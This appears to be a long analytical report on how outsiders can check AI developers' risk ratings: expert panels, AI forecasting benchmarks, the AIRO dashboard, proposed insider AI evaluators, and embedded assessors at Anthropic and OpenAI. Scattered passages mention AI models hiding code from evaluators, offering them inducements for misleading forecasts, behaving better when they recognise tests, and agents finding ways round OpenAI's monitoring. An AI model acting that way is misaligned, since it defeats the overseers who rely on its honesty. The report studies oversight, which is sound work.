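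A panel's estimate also depends on how the answers are averaged. If seven experts say 2% and three say 60%, the median is 2% and the mean is 19.4%. The Delphi experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes, so the mean for those outcomes could differ greatly from the typical opinion. The experts answered by dividing 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, so someone who had no idea and spread the points evenly would have put 20% on catastrophe.

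The longitudinal panel's figures are hard to combine into one probability because they depend on how fast AI progresses. *A major flaw* (2025), a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that even the panel's "slow" scenario describes something close to human-level AI. It also objected that the organisers took experts' predictions of what share of the panel would later choose each scenario and reported them as the scenarios' probabilities. Using those predictions to weight the 0.08% and 1% risk estimates could therefore give a misleading overall risk.

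The Delphi figures also can't simply be added up. The chance of at least one catastrophe from the five most severe risks could be as low as 21.5%, if the others happened only alongside the most likely one, or as high as 89.9%, if no two happened together. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts for this combined probability and warn against inferring it.

News coverage dropped some of these qualifications. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or cause millions of deaths, and gave the financial and intangible alternatives only further down. A reader who stopped at the first sentence and compared that figure with Anthropic's rating of "low" could have concluded that the company was hiding a catastrophic risk.

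### Checking one "low" rating

Expert panels have studied biological risk in the most detail, so the best candidate for a check is Anthropic's rating of the risk that its models will help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic raised this rating to "low" in its August 2026 risk report, which covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web. The closest panel estimates come from the 2025 biorisk study.

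| | Anthropic's rating | Biorisk study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Anthropic's | All developers' |
| Pathway | Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Any epidemic caused by people |
| Period | None stated | 2028 |
| Safeguards | Those Anthropic had in place | None, or an imagined set for the whole industry |
| Harm | "Catastrophic", with no number | More than 100,000 deaths |

They don't match on any of the five. A rough conversion is possible with some guesswork. The experts put the annual risk at 0.3% before considering the AI scenarios and 0.4% for AI with safeguards, so AI with safeguards would add about 0.1 percentage points. If Anthropic's models accounted for a third of that, they would add about 0.03% a year, or one chance in 3,000. Since each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the expected toll would be 30 or more deaths a year.

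Whether 0.1 points is "low" depends on what Anthropic means by the word. The calculation also assumes that safeguards work. Without them, the same subtraction gives 0.95 points, though DNA screening accounts for some of the difference. The panel could not have known that Anthropic's filters were off for contractors' conversations, so its estimate omits the fact that mattered most to the company's new rating.

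The surveys also concentrate on beginners, and Anthropic has largely stopped disputing that its best models could help them. Its *Claude Fable 5* system card treats Mythos 5 as having reached the lower biological threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, explains that the assessment concerned whether the newer model could replace expert researchers or considerably speed up their work. The review urges Anthropic to work with third parties on independent risk assessments. An expert panel could contribute to such an assessment, but only if it was asked about the right threshold.

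The better-known "low" rating, for misalignment, is even harder to check. The Delphi study estimates a 9% chance of a misalignment catastrophe if people take reasonable countermeasures and about 17% if they don't. But those figures cover every developer's systems over five years and include purely financial disasters. Both 2026 panels had also finished answering before Anthropic disclosed Model 2, the internal model that *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes as slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

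A useful question would name the developer, the pathway, the deadline and the number of deaths, and give the panel the developer's own account of its safeguards. The developer could then state its probability for the same event. If the two estimates were 0.01% and 1%, the panel and the developer would each have to explain the hundredfold difference, and the public could see which assumption produced it. Even with a difference that large, no outcome would show which estimate was right.

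### Numbers without a record of disasters

Defenders of expert panels argue that AI debates lack this kind of explanation. Murphy and colleagues complain that bold claims about AI rarely lead to "precise, falsifiable forecasts". People can also use numerical forecasts in calculations. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of research against the danger of engineered pandemics, used the 2022 tournament's forecasts as its "gold standard". It called them probably the best in the world but not necessarily correct. Governments have to decide how much to spend on DNA screening whether or not anyone offers a probability, and a poor estimate that people can criticise may be better than one that officials never state.

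Critics reply that such estimates can look like measurements when they aren't. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Hinton has nevertheless put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that research on biological risk from AI was at an early stage and often speculative. Saeri and colleagues describe their own figures as a summary of beliefs, not calibrated frequencies.

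The critics are right about the levels of risk, since no evidence shows that 0.3% is a better estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic than 0.03% or 3%. Panels might still be trustworthy about changes, such as how many times higher the risk becomes if models pass a test, but only one such estimate has had its condition met. That was the biorisk study's fivefold increase, and the next panel didn't give a higher figure. The most reliable results came from questions that an experiment could answer, such as how many novices would finish three laboratory tasks.

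Panels are also less independent of developers than they appear. In the longitudinal panel's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some of those who expected an early restriction argued that Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model showed that dangerous capabilities had arrived. When panelists rely on a developer's own decisions as evidence, a panel that agrees with the developer may only be repeating the developer's public judgment.

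## Forecasts made by AI models

AI models now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months, and they cost far less than an expert panel. An AI forecaster is usually a commercial model such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that makes it search for and weigh evidence before giving a probability. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes asking FutureSearch's forecaster whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% probability. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

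At that price, an organiser could ask hundreds of questions about one developer every week, and every question would have more than one or two forecasters, unlike some on Metaculus. But AI developers make most of the models behind these systems, and most of the evidence for the systems' accuracy comes from questions unlike those in an audit.

### How ForecastBench compares models with people

The best-known evidence comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Models give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, they can't have seen the answers in training. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains the scoring by working through the published code and data. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and half are "market"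 questions, which come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

Some questions are harder than others, so on market questions the institute subtracts the market's own Brier score from the forecaster's. Lower is better, and a negative result means that the forecaster beat the market. For the superforecasters the calculation is

0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, Cassi's, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters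 were equally accurate overall, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time.

Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. By August its adjusted score was −0.0220, 0.0047 better than theirs. On the published scale, where higher is better, the system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. The uncertainty around each score is several times larger than the gap between them.

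The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who all made their forecasts on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. Cassi's system answered different, later questions, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

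Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which makes them more accurate. Good Judgment has a financial interest in defending superforecasters because it sells their services, but the institute's caveats support part of the objection.

Forecasters on market questions see a recent market price before they answer, which is a more serious problem for an audit. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price, and that none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute also runs some simple models that can't search for news, both with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 that anyone would get by always answering 50%. With the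 price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored about 70.9 by copying it.

Systems that can search would do better than the simple models did without a market price, but Dominus's results don't show how much better. Questions about a developer's risk seldom have a useful market price to start from. For example, the prediction market on whether Anthropic would announce an ASL-4 model had only 13 traders.

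### Bots, crowds and professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, in which bots can't see the human forecasts. Each season, ten of its best forecasters, called Pros, answer some of the same questions as the bots. Metaculus combines the Pros into one team and the ten leading bots into another, then compares the teams. The table shows the bot team's average score per question. A negative score means the Pros did better.

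| Season | Bot team's score against Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros' lead in the latest season is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, down from nine of ten in the spring.

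The ordinary crowd is easier to beat. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) found in May that off-the-shelf models were nearly as accurate as its Community Prediction, which pools all users' forecasts. In the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, one of the platform's simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants. It was also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so most of the entrants it beat had not answered that many. More elaborate bots have since done better. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that one was leading the summer cup on 20 August, when AI agents held five of the top ten places. He works with Preseen, which builds such agents.

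Together, the ForecastBench and Metaculus results are good evidence that AI models match top human forecasters on short-term questions. The spring questions on Metaculus, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, were all due to resolve by the end of May.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began using AI models to forecast catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard that works as follows:

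1. The institute takes the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and allows only one model per family. At launch they were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.
2. Each model does its own research. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), it chooses web searches, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The process runs weekly.
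3. The dashboard shows each model's forecast and the unweighted median of all four, so a model with a better record counts no more than the others.

A global catastrophe means an event that kills at least 10% of humanity. The dashboard also covers smaller harms from epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment. These can reach a severity threshold through deaths or an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could count as equal to an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. This values each death at $2.2 million, about a quarter of the $8.75 million that Righetti used to value the harm from bioterrorism.

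The table shows the medians from 10 September.

| Deadline | Catastrophe caused by AI | Any global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The AI models' forecasts show risk rising quickly. Of the 0.47% risk by 2030, only 0.01 percentage points fall in the first year, and the remaining 0.46 points average about 0.14 a year. The models' median forecast for 2050 is three times the 2% that human experts gave to a similar question.

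For 2050, the individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The headline 6% is the median, which for four forecasts is the average of the middle two, here those from Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Neither of these can be above 7.5%, so neither can be below 4.5%, which puts Opus 5 well below the other three, including the other Anthropic model. The headline figure would still have been 6% if Opus 5 had given 0.001%, so anyone using the dashboard would benefit from looking at the individual forecasts too.

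AIRO also tests how the models' risk estimates depend on AI progress. Each model forecasts the highest score on the capability index in six months, then estimates the risk again assuming progress is faster or slower than expected. The median forecast for 10 March 2027 was a score of 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise an estimate of 0.47% to about 0.67%. Anyone will be able to check the index forecast in March, but not the factor of 1.42.

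Even if these probabilities are right, they can't show whether Anthropic's rating of "low" understates the risk. The probabilities cover all developers together, and the dashboard's models use the open web for research, so they have no more information than the public about unreleased models or failed safeguards. The institute describes automated forecasting as a supplement to asking people.

### Forecasters made by the companies under audit

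OpenAI and Anthropic built all four of AIRO's original models, so the companies whose products create the risk also made the models that forecast it. A company could influence the forecasts without rigging them, because it decides what its models learn about its own safety work and how they respond to questions about AI risk. Buying a forecast from a startup doesn't avoid this, because most startups build on the same commercial models.

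The models' published forecasts put the risk above the human experts' estimate, so they show no obvious sign of being skewed to reassure people. But developers have reasons to exaggerate AI's dangers as well as to play them down, so a high forecast doesn't prove independence. The models also draw on what the developers publish, so, like human panellists, they may only repeat a developer's own judgement.

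Mixing models from different companies helps with some of this. The Metaculus review of AI forecasting recommends combining three to seven forecasts from different model families, and cites bot builders who included xAI's Grok because its errors differed from those of other models. Metaculus found in the spring that its top bot scored −4.51 against the Pros and that teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but much larger teams did worse because they included weak bots.

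Averaging forecasts from several models helps when some are too high and others too low, but it doesn't remove an error that all the models share. They might share one because they learned from the same text or because every developer would like AI to look manageable.

AIRO's selection rule makes the ensemble less diverse than it could be, because it limits model families but not companies. Suppose all four models' honest forecasts would be 6%, but one company has trained its two models to forecast 1%. The median then falls to 3.5%. With one model from each of four companies, only one forecast would be 1%, and the median would stay at 6%. Since systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also reached parity on ForecastBench, an ensemble of four companies' models might lose little accuracy.

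Organisers could also look for favouritism by asking each model the same question about its own maker and about a rival. If Anthropic's model put the chance of a serious incident at 2% for Anthropic and 4% for OpenAI, while OpenAI's model gave the reverse, at least one of them would be biased or badly informed. If both gave 2% for Anthropic and 4% for OpenAI, they might still share a mistake, but neither would be favouring its maker. Organisers could run this test without waiting for an incident.

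### From short questions to rare catastrophes

A forecaster can top these leaderboards while being badly wrong about small probabilities. Imagine a model that says 1% whenever the true chance is 0.1%. It exaggerates the risk tenfold, but it expects to lose only

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

on the Brier score for each such question. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions, which was itself too small to be meaningful, is nearly 60 times as large. ForecastBench therefore can't show whether AIRO's 0.47% should be 0.05% or 5%.

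Forecasting tournaments may reward practices that make bots less useful for auditing developers' self-reported risk levels. Metaculus reports that 38% of the prizewinning bots in its autumn 2025 tournament capped their forecasts at a minimum and maximum, and that prizewinners with caps tended to score higher than those without. A cap limits the penalty when a bot misreads a question and would otherwise answer with near certainty. But a bot that never forecasts below 1% can't distinguish a catastrophe with a 1-in-100 chance from one with a 1-in-10,000 chance.

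According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the idea of a conditional question. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought models were still behind top superforecasters on such questions. A new test was due within months. AIRO's capability forecasts are conditional, so their accuracy is less certain than the headline ForecastBench results suggest.

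Researchers at the institute are also testing causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a real AI developer. If models confuse correlation with cause even in the game, their estimates of how much a safeguard reduces risk would deserve little trust.

The other reason for doubt is that human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year. In Alexander's example, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of that year. A forecaster that underestimates progress will probably also predict dangerous capabilities too late, but its estimate of harm could still be too high or too low.

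### Evaluators inside the company

One way to make AI forecasters more useful is to show them information that outsiders can't see, as the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposed in June in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*. A government agency, or an organisation it hires, would build several forecasting systems on top of leading models. These "evaluators" could read, but not change, the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer.

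Each evaluator would independently estimate the probability of particular disasters over periods from one month to a year if the company carried on with its plans. If the forecasts crossed a set level, the company would have to pause development of its most advanced models while people carried out an extensive audit. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

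Abaluck argues for forecasts because capability thresholds may trigger a response too late. A company's tests may miss a dangerous ability, or find it only after the model has it. An AI evaluator reading a developer's files could raise its forecast during training. Humans could in principle read the same files, but they couldn't continuously cover those of every developer.

To show how precise the questions must be, Abaluck gives an example about a future OpenAI model.

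| Part of the question | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives general API access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Place | Anywhere in the world |
| Role of the model | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or access contributed substantially |

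An API lets other companies' software use the model. The safeguards in the example are training the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, checking the identity of customers who make high-risk queries, and giving different users different levels of access.

This question is much closer to an audit question than any AIRO question, because it specifies the company, the model and the number of deaths. An evaluator's answer of 0.1% would imply an expected toll of at least 1,000 deaths. OpenAI could publish its own probability for comparison.

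Some parts would still cause disputes. OpenAI might introduce two of the three safeguards, and the question doesn't specify whether the condition would then be met. The time available for an incident also depends on the release date, with 17 months after a release on 1 January 2028 but only 12 after one at the end of May. The last row would be the hardest to resolve, because after an attack investigators would have to identify the attackers, obtain their conversations with GPT-7 and decide whether they could have succeeded without it. That could take years and would depend partly on OpenAI's records.

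The example also covers only a release without safeguards, so a regulator would need a second forecast for a release with them. As with any pair of conditional forecasts, the difference between the two might not be the effect of the safeguards. Abaluck accepts that regulators want to know how much each possible measure would reduce the risk. He thinks conditional forecasts can show that regulators need to act, but not what they should do.

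### What the evaluators would have to prove

Abaluck wants evidence that the evaluators work before regulators rely on them. The evaluators should first show that inside information helps them beat public forecasts of, for example, release dates, unreleased models' benchmark scores and changes in company valuations. They should then forecast events more closely related to catastrophe. For example, they could predict how much later models will speed up the training of larger neural networks. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made the training of a small network run about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled person. Other tests would cover laboratory troubleshooting, security failures short of a disaster, and how well models persuade people to buy a product or exercise.

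On all of these, the evaluators would have to do better than superforecasters or prediction markets. When Abaluck wrote, he judged that the best models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters. The July results weaken that objection, but they don't show whether a model can find the important facts in millions of lines of code and notes.

He also warns against picking the evaluator with the best past score, since it may have been lucky. In his analysis of ForecastBench, he chose each round's model using only earlier results.

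Passing these tests would make evaluators credible about what a model can do, because questions about capabilities resolve often. It would be weaker evidence that they can estimate the chance of a disaster that kills a million people, because that chance depends on attackers whose plans don't appear in a developer's files.

### Hidden files and trade secrets

A company facing a shutdown would have a strong reason to hide bad news from the evaluators. Abaluck proposes regular audits of whether the records are complete, with penalties that rise from fines to loss of permission to train models and criminal charges. These would deter a company that knew it was hiding something, but would do less about facts that nobody had written down or that were outside the files the evaluators could read. For example, an evaluator's chance of noticing that Anthropic's weapons filters were off for contractors'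 conversations would have depended on whether it could see the settings of systems in daily use.

AI models might also hide code from the evaluators on their own initiative, or offer the evaluators something in return for a misleading forecast. Abaluck would use evaluators of different origins, keep their identities secret from companies, and raise an alarm if the models and evaluators communicate at all. He doesn't think models can be entirely prevented from concealing things, and he wants evaluators to allow for this in their forecasts.

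Keeping the evaluators' identity secret would be difficult, because few companies make models that are good enough. A developer could run its notes past copies of the likely candidates and rewrite whatever raised their risk estimates. The choice of evaluator also affects independence. If OpenAI were the developer under review, an evaluator built on its own model would be assessing its maker, and using Anthropic's instead would give a competitor's model access to OpenAI's secrets.

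To protect those secrets, the evaluators would run on secure computers with no outgoing connection. They would release only probabilities and, for the regulator, sealed explanations, so the public would see a number without the reasons for it. Even a probability alone can reveal confidential information. A forecast that an unreleased model will double the best score on a benchmark would be valuable to rivals and investors, so the regulator would have to delay publishing many of the forecasts that could prove the evaluators' accuracy.

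### Where to set the trigger

Abaluck does not specify the trigger level. He says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would clearly require immediate action, and that even a modest risk could justify a shutdown. The right level depends on what a pause costs and what it prevents. Suppose a pause costs $10 billion and eliminates the risk of an epidemic that would kill a million people. If each life is valued at $8.75 million, the pause is worth its cost when the risk is above about 0.11%. At AIRO's $2.2 million per death, the break-even risk is about 0.45%. Even with perfect forecasts, regulators would have to agree on the value of a life, which differs fourfold between two sources in the same field.

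They would also need a rule for combining risks. Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the largest single risk. With a trigger of 1%, a company with five separate risks of 0.9% each could then continue, although the chance of at least one disaster would be about 4.4% if the risks were independent.

Forecasts also vary from one model to another and from week to week. On AIRO's question about 2050, a trigger of 5% would have gone off for GPT-6 Astra and not for Opus 5. Now imagine a weekly forecast that is normally below the trigger but has a 5% chance of crossing it through random variation. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

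1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

Abaluck's rule for resuming already requires the risk to stay low for a fixed period. Requiring the risk to stay high for several weeks before a pause would prevent most false alarms, but it would also slow the response to a real one.

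## Outside assessors with and without inside access

Abaluck proposes placing AI systems as evaluators inside every leading developer. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun with human evaluators, and during 2026 they let small teams from other organisations read internal files, question staff, test unreleased models and publish some of what they found. These assessors can check facts that forecasters can only guess at, although the companies still control much of what the assessors see and publish.

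### Who may review a risk report

Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report once a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research, but the company itself decides whether a model has crossed it. If it wrongly decides that a model hasn't, no review is required, even though that is when a reviewer would be most useful.

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust can get around this by requesting a review themselves, a power they have had since April 2026. Anthropic also needs their approval for its choice of reviewer. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works there.

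In a required review, Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board, with only legally required redactions, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Reviewers can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information, and they must judge whether the redactions in the public version were justified. The trustees can veto Anthropic's choice of reviewer, a check that doesn't exist for borrowers who pay for their own credit ratings, but Anthropic still draws up the list of candidates.

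### A conclusion METR accepted and an argument it didn't

In the part of the February 2026 report that METR reviewed, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already reached the top of most of the company's automated tests.

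METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes the employee survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer.

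Five survey participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. The survey's title and wording also hinted at the expected result. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it had read only summaries of its conversations with them.

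METR also objected to the logic, because AI that can't fully automate research might still run all the experiments while people choose the direction, and that could speed up progress dangerously. The table gives METR's verdicts on four of Anthropic's claims.

| Anthropic's claim | Quality of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research | Significant problems | Yes |
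| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant problems | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant problems | Yes |
| It would be very low even if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that the model wasn't capable enough, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the original report alone. A good forecaster with no inside access could therefore have reached the right answer, but would not have known how little the survey contributed to it.

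Anthropic had the right to veto publication of this review. It didn't use the veto and redacted nothing.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR had much more inside access for its next review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require some redactions.

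By then METR had been studying Anthropic's research for two months. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Donors fund METR, which announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

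METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unredacted version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using numbers from the unredacted version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

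In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. A single rating of "low" would have hidden this disagreement about capability.

Even people with this much access couldn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR measured progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When it included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, concluded from the public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right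 now*, Cotra (2026) also notes that Anthropic had just told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Readers can't easily decide between these views, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and lists which important pieces of evidence METR's staff could and couldn't discuss. The staff also say that both they and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of what they had seen.

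Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for the job. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) disputes the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too small and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

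The November findings are some evidence against the charge of favouritism, since METR publicly contradicted the company's wording. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company about to sell shares may not mind hearing that its research has doubled in speed. The findings also don't answer the objection about power, because the company can ask METR to leave, unlike a bank dealing with its supervisor.

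Anthropic has other assessors with less access and narrower rights to publish, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more to lose than METR if its findings frighten customers. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

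### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors on 16 November. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would get employee-like access, but the agreements give them narrower access.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
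| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Analysis of the models' internal workings |

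All four can publish, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reserves the company's right to redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), bar OpenAI from removing a finding just because it is unfavourable, but OpenAI can remove the evidence behind it. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

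Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the agreements. OpenAI pays for computing power, equipment and office space but pays nothing to Transluce or its staff. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access, which OpenAI may grant or refuse, and will publish a record of its requests and what it received. Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes.

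Goodfire's work is the least like an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She argued that conversations matter because staff can point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before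 assessors publish them.

Assessors with limited access can still find facts that no forecaster would have known to ask about. In an earlier three-week exercise, researchers from METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR reported in October that the researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began, though it does now.

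### A review from public evidence

Outsiders can sometimes assess a developer's claims without its permission. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether the model was much more useful in practice for finding flaws.

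Epoch AI's review improved on both the alarm and the cynicism that met the announcement, because it split one claim into two and found that one had better support than the other. It also covered cyberattacks, for which Anthropic has no capability threshold. The question suited an outsider because it concerned a model's capabilities, which could be compared with a past trend.

The same method would not have worked on the August report, where the dispute was about figures in the private version. It also would not reveal much about how a company behaves before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the break-in at Hugging Face as its example. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests on the final version of a model could not have caught it. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, and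 some risks depend on factors such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model inside the company. Apollo sells evaluation services and gains if companies accept its argument for embedded evaluators, but the Hugging Face case supports that argument.

Access isn't sufficient either. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that assessors also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat METR's reasoning, whereas anyone can repeat Epoch AI's from the same public evidence.

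### How much assurance a forecast gives

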